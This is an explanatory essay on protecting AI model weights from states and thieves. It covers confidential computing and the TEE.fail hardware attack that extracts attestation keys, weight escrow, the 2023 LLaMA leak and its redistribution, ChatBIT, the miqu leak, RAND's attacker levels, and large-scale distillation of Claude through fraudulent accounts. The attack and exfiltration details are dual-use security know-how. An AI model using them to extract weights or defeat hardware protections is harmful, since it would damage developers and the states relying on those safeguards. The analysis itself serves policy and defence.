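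This is still hosted access, because OpenAI would operate the service and could close it remotely. But the Emirati government could send police into the building, which it cannot do in Texas. Encrypted disks would limit what the police got, as long as OpenAI kept the keys abroad. Running machines would still be vulnerable, because ordinary chips can only compute with unencrypted weights. The government could also pressure local staff to help. If it took the weights, though, it would lose OpenAI's cooperation and probably its access to American chips, which may be worth more to it than one model.

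### Encrypted execution on locked hardware

Encrypted execution, usually called confidential computing, aims to keep the weights secret even from whoever owns the machine. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check the chip's signature.
2. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the chip signs a report containing that fingerprint.
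3. The developer's server, which may be in another country, checks the report. If the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The machine decrypts the weights only inside protected memory, which its owner's other programs cannot read.

The developer can also make the key expire, say after 24 hours. If the developer stops sending new keys, and the approved software deletes the old one, the model stops. OpenAI could use this to shut down a model in Abu Dhabi, and police who carried off the servers would have only encrypted files. The machine's owner also could not retrain the model, since the chip would not release the key to altered software.

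On a closed network, the machine cannot contact the developer for a key. The developer could put a key server inside the network, but the government would control the building it was in. Staff could instead carry in a new key every month, but a military customer has good reason to refuse that, because a missed delivery would shut down a system it depends on.

The protection is also weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, an attacker can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one and request the weights. A host state that has seized a data centre has that access. Its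 best chance is to attack a machine quietly, before the developer notices and stops issuing keys.

Nvidia has offered the technology since its H100 generation, and its later chips extend it to the links between processors, which matters for a model that needs eight or more of them. Cloud companies including Microsoft and Google rent out machines that have it, mostly to customers who want to hide their own data from the cloud company. Developers disclose much less about whether they use it to protect their largest models.

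### Depositing weights with a third party

A state that relies on a foreign model may worry less about secrecy than about losing access to the model. Under an escrow arrangement, the developer deposits the weights with a third party, which releases them only if certain events occur, such as the developer going bankrupt or ending the service without notice. Businesses have long used escrow for the source code of software they depend on.

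An escrow deposit for a model would need to include the weights, the serving software and instructions. The escrow agent should receive all three for each version and run the model to check that it works. Storage is cheap, but the customer would need to have enough chips ready, or it could wait months to use the model.

Escrow could make a state less eager to demand a copy of the weights in advance, but it would also create another place from which to seize one. The customer's government can raid an escrow agent in its own country, and the developer's home government can forbid an agent there to release the copy. Using an agent in a third country avoids both problems, as long as neither side can put enough pressure on that country.

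Cryptography can reduce the reliance on a single agent. Suppose the developer encrypts the deposit with a key s, a large number. It picks another random number a and calculates

f(x) = s + a · x

using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. It keeps f(1), gives f(2) to the customer state and f(3) to a neutral body. One value alone says nothing about s, but any two are enough to work it out; for instance, s = 2f(1) − f(2). The customer and the neutral body could then open the deposit without the developer, while a raid on either one would get nothing usable.

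None of this helps the developer after a release. Once the customer has the key and the file, it has a copy like any other and can keep it after the reason for the release has passed. A developer that objects to some uses of its model would have to object before making the deposit.

Some escrow firms now advertise their services for AI models, but public examples of a leading developer depositing its weights for a government are hard to find. A government with enough bargaining power may see little need for escrow, since it can ask to have the model on its own machines from the start, as Los Alamos did.

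## The 2023 Llama leak and why it could not be undone

In March 2023, the weights of Meta's newest language model, Llama, leaked online about a week after the company began sharing them with outside researchers. Meta's lawyers got some copies taken down, but they could not get them all removed.

### From approved researchers to 4chan

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a way for researchers without much computing power to study such models. Meta neither hosted LLaMA for the public nor published the weights. Researchers in universities, companies, governments and civil-society groups could apply for access. Meta decided case by case and sent those it approved a download link, under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

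On 3 March someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan for downloading the files over BitTorrent. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

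Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, published an account of how he got the files and passed them on. His torrent download was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the files he had already downloaded, he found Meta's original link, which the leaker had accidentally included. The link still worked, and he used it to download straight from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At two bytes per weight, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which takes 18 minutes to download at that speed.

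Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare, which did not charge for downloads. Most such services charge for each gigabyte downloaded, which could have cost him thousands of dollars. He pointed his download script at the new location and announced it on Twitter in a post that got more than 140,000 views. He assumed that thousands of people downloaded the model as a result.

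Presser also thought Meta could identify the leaker, because it had probably generated a separate link for each approved researcher. That would have let Meta punish the leaker and might have deterred others, but it would not have recovered the files.

### Takedown requests and the copyright question

Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where programmers share code and models, and Meta asked both to take it down. On 20 March a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which targeted Presser's download script. Other users had made their own versions of his project, and the firm said most or all of them infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects.

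One email had removed hundreds of pages. But Presser's project was a tool for downloading the weights, and removing it did not affect the torrent or the files on people's machines. The notice also came 17 days after the 4chan post.

Websites have a strong reason to cooperate under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, because a site that promptly removes material after a valid notice avoids liability for what its users posted. The site does not have to decide whether the claim is right. The user can object, and the site then restores the material unless the claimant sues. Such notices work well against a company like GitHub, which has an address and assets to lose. To stop the torrent, Meta would have had to identify each person sharing it, probably through their internet provider, and sue them in whichever country they lived in.

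Meta's copyright in the weights was also doubtful. American copyright law protects original human expression, and effort alone does not qualify. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, because putting names in alphabetical order took work but no creativity. Training a model takes far more work, but a program sets the weights without anyone choosing them. A developer could reply that the weights result from its engineers' creative choices in selecting the training data and designing the model. This argument seems weaker to the extent that the engineers could not have predicted any particular weight. No court had settled the question when Meta sent its notices.

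Meta's other legal options had gaps too. The licence bound the researchers who had accepted it, but not others who downloaded the model from the torrent. Trade-secret law can punish the person who discloses a secret, but is much less useful against strangers once the secret is public.

### What people built with LLaMA

At first many people who tried LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser, an outsider, traced the problem to the program Meta had supplied for running the model, which chose words too randomly and did nothing to prevent repetition. Within days he had fixed these settings without changing the weights, and he found the output close to that of GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier model.

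Hardware was a bigger obstacle. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up 130 gigabytes, while Nvidia's A100 chip has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing each weight in one byte shrinks the model to 65 gigabytes, usually with little loss of quality. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest model on a single A100, and that the programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-weight version working on a laptop.

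LLaMA could continue a text, but Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation. On 6 March Presser guessed that someone would turn it into a personal ChatGPT within two years. A week later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, which they had made by training the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. They used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model and spent less than $600 in total. This was a form of distillation, and simpler than the method Presser had in mind.

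The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta. Another group of university researchers, who made a chatbot called Vicuna, found a way around the licence. For each weight they published only the difference

Δ = w_Vicuna − w_LLaMA

so that anyone who already had LLaMA could add the differences and get Vicuna. The group had not distributed Meta's weights, but by then its readers could easily find them elsewhere.

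Meta's legal claims therefore restrained some people, mainly those with reputations and employers to protect, but did much less to restrain anonymous users. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought this was the worst possible outcome. He told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public "but accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out" (*Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*).

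There was little sign of serious harm in those first weeks. A 4chan user, Alfredo Ortega, put LLaMA into a chatbot that other users prompted to produce hate speech, though he said he had downloaded the model legitimately. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote that the predicted wave of malicious use of language models did not seem to have produced any documented cases. However, a lack of documented cases is weaker evidence that a leaked model is not being misused than it is for a hosted one, because the developer of a leaked model has no records of how people use it.

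### The senators' letter and Meta's move to open release

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They complained that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

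The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done since to limit the damage. They also asked whether it had considered hosted access, in which researchers could run the model only in an environment that Meta controlled. They did not ask Meta to get the model back. Meta was an American company answerable to Congress, but it could no longer meet such a demand, so the senators could only hope to influence its next release.

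Six weeks later, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, and this time it allowed most commercial uses. Meta probably had stronger reasons for this than the leak. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Meta had released an earlier model, OPT-175B, in a similar semi-public way. The senators pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reports that Meta said within days of the leak that it would continue its open research. But the leak weakened the case for holding back, since anyone determined to misuse a Meta model already had one. It also showed Meta how much outside programmers would do with its models for free.

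### Which Llama did Chinese military researchers use?

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on a Llama model. Two of the six researchers came from institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body, and the others from two universities. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, wrote that the team had used "Llama 2 13B", which they said Meta had released in February 2023. Llama 2 came out in July of that year, so either the model name or the date is wrong.

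The difference matters because Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, but never did so with the first LLaMA. The researchers' own abstract, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), points to the first model by calling their starting point "LLaMA-13B". Another Chinese team used that name for the first generation, with separate entries for "LLaMA-13B" and "LLaMA2-13B" in its model list, *YuLan-LLaMA-2-13B* (2023).

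Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also says that ChatBIT's base model is a Llama 2 model. But he traces it to Meta's February 2023 paper and says it was trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the first LLaMA. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* repeated the mistake in 2025.

ChatBIT was therefore very probably built on the model that leaked, though it is less certain that the team used a leaked copy. Meta gave LLaMA to academics, so one of the university researchers could have applied and been approved. But unauthorised copies had been easy to find for more than a year by the time the paper appeared, and downloading one was simpler than applying.

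ChatBIT looks modest. Zhang and colleagues collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to retrain the model for military questions. ChatBIT then scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B on four standard measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The scores show that the retraining worked, but not that ChatBIT was right more often. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

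Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. Its licence prohibited military use and espionage, but Meta had few ways of enforcing those terms, even for models it had published on purpose. It therefore made little practical difference to a military laboratory in Beijing whether a model had been released or leaked. Cheung describes how researchers at AVIC, a Chinese state-owned aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan the jamming of enemy radar. The researchers reported that it raised the score of their simulated jammer by 25 to 31 per cent.

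Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available for US national security work, although its licence still barred military applications (Fortune, 2024). Meta could waive that rule for the US government, but the Chinese researchers had been able to use Llama without its permission. They also soon had less need for Meta's models. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, judged that the Chinese military had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025.

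### The Mistral leak of 2024

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an older model the company had made by retraining Llama 2. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer trace a file's source.

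Mensch left a comment on the model's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might credit Mistral. He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model. Mistral had better models on the way, so it had little to gain from a legal fight over an old one.

Meta and Mistral had each given their model's weights to outsiders, and in each case one of those outsiders passed them on, so neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems. A developer that puts its model on a customer's machines takes the same risk, even if it trusts the customer's management, unless the hardware prevents anyone from copying the weights.

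### Who is left to threaten after a leak

A state can only force a company to do what the company is able to do. X was able to block the accounts that Brazil's Supreme Court wanted blocked, so the court could keep up the pressure until the company complied. By April 2023, Meta could not have withdrawn LLaMA however much a government fined it, because it could not recall the leaked copies. A fine might still have made Meta and other developers more careful with their next models.

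The government could instead have gone after the people who held copies, but it would have needed to reach nearly all of them. Suppose 1,000 people have the model, and the government has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each of them to delete it. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and a single surviving copy is enough to start a new torrent.

A state does not always need to eliminate every copy, though. It can order websites to remove the model and forbid companies on its territory to offer it, which would stop most casual and commercial use. Meta's notices had some of this effect even without a court ruling. These measures do little against foreign military laboratories or careful criminals, usually the users a government worries about most.

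A leak also weakens the developer's bargaining power. Before the leak, Meta could refuse LLaMA to anyone it distrusted, and a state that wanted the model had to apply or find someone who would share it. Afterwards, Meta could only withhold later models, as it has since done with some of them in the European Union. The developer's home state loses the same control. In June 2026 the Trump administration could keep foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models by giving orders to Anthropic, because Anthropic hosted them. A similar order to Meta would not have affected the copies of LLaMA already abroad.

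LLaMA is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a closely guarded model leaked. Meta had been sending the files to approved researchers for a week, so it had already accepted some risk that they would spread. The model was also modest for its time, roughly comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, and people needed some skill to run it. No state was in a dispute with Meta over LLaMA, so no government tried seriously to contain it. A government that saw the leaked model as a weapon might have pressed internet providers and hosting companies much harder.

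The model's size would also matter. Willison could run a version of LLaMA on a laptop, but a model as large as Kimi K3 needs data-centre chips. Thousands of people could still download and store it, but far fewer could run it, and many of those would have to rent the hardware. If a state got cloud companies to cooperate, it would have a real chance of stopping the renters from using the model, though it could not take away their copies.

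## Theft by a state instead of a demand

Developers guard their best current models much more closely than Meta guarded LLaMA. A state that wants one of those models can either press the developer to supply it or try to steal the weights. The better choice depends mostly on how likely the developer is to give in.

### Comparing a demand with a theft

The expected value of a demand to the state is

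demand = qV − K

where q is the chance that the developer complies, V is the value of a model that the developer supports, and K is the cost of pressing, such as lost investment and angry users. The expected value of an attempted theft is

theft = pS − T − rL

where p is the chance that the theft succeeds, S is the value of a copy without the developer's support, T is the cost of the operation, r is the chance of exposure, and L is the cost of the retaliation that would follow.

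S is usually smaller than V, because a thief gets no updates or help with faults and has to find the hardware to run the copy. But S can be larger for some purposes. The interior ministry in the earlier example wanted to use the model to sort private messages, which the developer's terms forbade. A supported model that refuses this work is worth nothing to the ministry for this purpose, but a stolen copy would do it once the ministry's engineers had retrained it.

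This table uses invented values, with V at 100, K at 10, S at 40, T at 5, r at 0.5 and L at 20.

| Option | Calculation | Value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Home state makes a demand, q = 0.7 | 0.7 × 100 − 10 | 60 |
| Rival state makes a demand, q = 0.05 | 0.05 × 100 − 10 | −5 |
| Rival state attempts theft, p = 0.5 | 0.5 × 40 − 5 − 0.5 × 20 | 5 |
| Rival state attempts theft after better security, p = 0.3 | 0.3 × 40 − 5 − 0.5 × 20 | −3 |

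The rival state would lose by making a demand, because the developer would almost certainly ignore it. Theft is worth only 5 to the rival, but that is better than doing nothing. If better security pushed p below 0.375, the rival would expect to lose from theft. The developer's home state could get a similar result by threatening harsher retaliation, since theft is worth nothing to the rival if L rises to 30.

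A home state could also steal the model, and would probably find it easier. If its intelligence service had a 90 per cent chance of success and spent only 2, theft would be worth 24, still far below the 60 it can expect from a demand. Theft would be better only if q fell below 0.34, meaning the developer refused about two demands in three. A home state in that position would also have legal ways to take the model openly.

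These sums omit the possibility that a state makes demands and spies at the same time, though exposure of the spying would make the developer less willing to cooperate. They also omit the fall in a stolen copy's value as newer models come out. A theft that takes three years may yield a model no better than one anyone can download for free.

### RAND's five kinds of attacker

Security staff and regulators often discuss the chance of theft using terms from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Some categories, such as software flaws and stolen passwords, are familiar from ordinary computer crime. Others cover suppliers, bribery and extortion, and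 physical entry, up to a military takeover of the building.

The researchers then defined five levels of attacker, called operational capacities, based on the people, time and money behind an operation. For each one, they described a security level that should stop attackers at that level.

| Attacker capacity | Rough size of the operation | Security level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
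| OC2: professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those bodies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

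To connect attackers with defences, the experts scored how feasible each vector was for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a vector first appears in the lowest security level for which the vector scored above 1 at the corresponding capacity. For example, if a vector scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the defence against it would first appear in SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably infeasible for all attackers below OC4.

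The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not estimates of p. A determined state can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. In practice, a failed attempt may alert the developer and make the next one harder.

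Repeated attempts cost a state less than they would cost a criminal, because the state already has the staff and tools. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. An operation against one AI company would add only a small fraction to such a budget, so T may be low even when the skills took years to build. An OC5 operation could still cost more than training a model, so it makes sense mainly for a state that lacks the chips or know-how to train an equivalent itself.

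The experts agreed less about states than about amateurs and criminals, and less about spying and physical intrusion than about ordinary hacking. The framework is therefore least certain for state attackers, who matter most here. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a serious risk.

RAND's researchers mostly assume that a state attacker is foreign, but they warn that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Such a service may be able to enter a company's building, tap its cables and compel its staff to cooperate.

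The highest security level conflicts with how developers make money. A company that sells hosted access has to keep its model connected to the internet, and the study concluded that nobody could yet protect a connected model against the most capable attackers. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with two of the researchers, reports that the necessary measures, including isolated networks for work on the weights and hardware that never releases them unencrypted, could take five years to put in place. The article also notes that a thief can copy weights without altering the original, so the developer may never notice. That lowers r, the chance of exposure, compared with the theft of something the owner would miss.

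### What developers promise and what the law requires

In 2025, developers mostly claimed they could stop criminals, not states. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it adopted a security standard called ASL-3, which it said was meant to protect the weights against most non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable state operations. In August, xAI said its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

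Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels directly. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These were recommendations for models that reached certain thresholds, so they do not show how well Google protected its existing models.

One of Anthropic's measures is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, which relies on the weights being large. If the limit were one megabyte a second, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 18 days to leave instead of minutes, giving the security team time to notice the unusual flow.

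In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, partly because it thought a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without government help. That view of the engineering problem is reasonable and fits RAND's findings. It also means a customer or government should not assume that a leading developer can protect its weights from a major intelligence agency that makes stealing them a priority.

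Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but they would not suffer all the harm from a theft. If a rival state used a stolen model to attack hospitals, much of the harm would fall on the hospitals. Lawmakers have therefore begun to impose security duties on developers, though fairly loose ones.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the law must specify which attackers they aim to stop. The code lists insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the developer should expect. A developer of a leading model would find it hard to argue that it did not expect interest from states, but the code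 does not set a RAND level for it to meet.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law makes it easier to hold a company to its promises, but a company that promised only to stop criminals could comply and still have its weights stolen by a state.

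### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented recent theft from a leading AI developer involved know-how rather than weights. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train and run its models. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

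American authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had stressed his application to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, in which he said he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power.

In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

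Two months later the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, along with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected to it. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

The case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable material from a company with strong security, but it is weak evidence that China's government steals AI technology. It also suggests that L, the loss a state suffers from retaliation, may often be small. The people and organisations punished here were an engineer, a start-up and some investors. If a state merely encourages ambitious people to bring technology home, its rivals will struggle to prove that it ordered any particular theft and to justify punishing it.

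### Has any state stolen a frontier model's weights?

There is no well-known public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model. The documented leaks, of LLaMA and Mistral's miqu, came from people who had access through the developers or their customers. A hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 read employees' discussions of the company's technology but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual.

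States can break into well-defended organisations, and they want AI technology. RAND lists severe breaches at Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. It automated much of its hacking with Claude, so it was using one AI developer's product to steal from others.

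The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states never became public. If states had stolen leading weights three times, and each theft had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public so far, the chance that all three were still secret would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. A state that succeeds also has reason to keep the theft secret, because the developer might otherwise change its security and its home state might retaliate.

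Some reports of stolen models are actually about distillation, which can violate a company's terms and involve fraud but never gives the distiller the weights. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* described foreign actors breaking into American networks to extract models. But the White House memorandum behind the story, as quoted by Lawfare, was about campaigns "to distill US frontier AI systems".

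### Distillation as a partial substitute

RAND counted distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, as one of its 38 attack vectors. The training can work just as it does on ordinary text, except that the text comes from a more capable model and covers the tasks the distiller chose.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

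Some of this went beyond copying answers. Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards in training, so that its new model could learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its models to avoid those topics. If so, Claude helped build censorship into another model, and Anthropic learned of it only by studying the traffic.

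Anthropic later reported much larger figures. In June it told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as Euronext reported. By September it had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they wrote that since at least late 2024 six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

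| Accused company | Anthropic's count, February 2026 | Anthropic's count, September 2026 | Named by the three agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new total | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Yes |
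| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

### The accused companies' replies and the quality of the evidence

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. TechInformed reported that none of the three accused in February had responded by publication. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer requests for comment on the September advisory.

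China's government responded on behalf of the accused companies. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, credited the country's AI progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

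In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee who was not speaking for the company, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a leading model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also complained of a lack of evidence.

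Xia's joke is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build Kimi K3 from Fable, but a weaker one that it didn't use Fable at all. Anthropic had briefly offered the model in June before withdrawing it, and a developer can add distilled answers late in training. The three agencies repeated the claim in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data". Anthropic's own report that month does not support this. Its account of Moonshot mentions Claude Opus, and Zhipu is the only company it describes as targeting Fable.

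The agencies also got some dates wrong. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but the list of models it supposedly distilled to train them includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave, which ended in mid-2025.

Anthropic's evidence is more specific. It says it traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation, though Google's example involved only 100,000 queries. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours tighter controls on chip exports to China. It has published totals and examples but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attributions.

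The totals may also include exchanges that were not used as training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of those exchanges, but Anthropic does not say that it saved them all. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering work.

Several Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale. It is much less clear that this was "the critical core" of their development, as the agencies wrote. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 151 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion, more than 200 times as many. Distilled answers may matter more than their volume suggests, because developers use them late in training, when a smaller amount of good data can greatly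 improve reasoning and coding. The distiller still has to supply the rest of the training data, the chips and the engineers.

The Chinese state's role is also uncertain. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker charge than saying they acted on its orders. The difference may not matter much to a government that wants strong domestic models, since it benefits either way.

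### Why a state might prefer distillation to theft

Distillation is cheap. Those 151 billion tokens would cost less than $4 million at $25 per million, Anthropic's list price for output from the Opus models that Alibaba targeted. Distillation is also relatively safe. When Anthropic asked the US government for help with Alibaba in June, Osmonbekov (2026) noted that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

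The calculation for theft also applies to distillation, with different values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a distilled model is worth 20 to the rival state, half as much as a stolen copy. The attempt costs 4 and has a 90 per cent chance of success. Exposure is also 90 per cent likely, but the loss from retaliation would be only 5. Distillation is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 4 − 0.9 × 5, or 9.5, compared with 5 for theft. A state could reasonably choose the less valuable product because it is easier to get and the punishment is milder.

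Better protection of the weights would make distillation more attractive relative to theft, since it guards only against theft. Developers need separate defences for their hosted services. Anthropic bans networks of fake accounts, asks suspicious users to prove their identity, and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The three agencies advise companies to go further and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. This would make the data less useful, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without being told why.

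### What distillation fails to copy

A distilled model is a new model with its own weights, and it usually learns only part of what the original can do. Kratsios told the president in April that foreign actors could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying that Chinese companies distil American models and so "can never get ahead of us". His conclusion doesn't follow, because a company can train a model on another model's answers and then improve it through its own research. Kimi K3's design, for example, includes ideas that outside researchers have praised.

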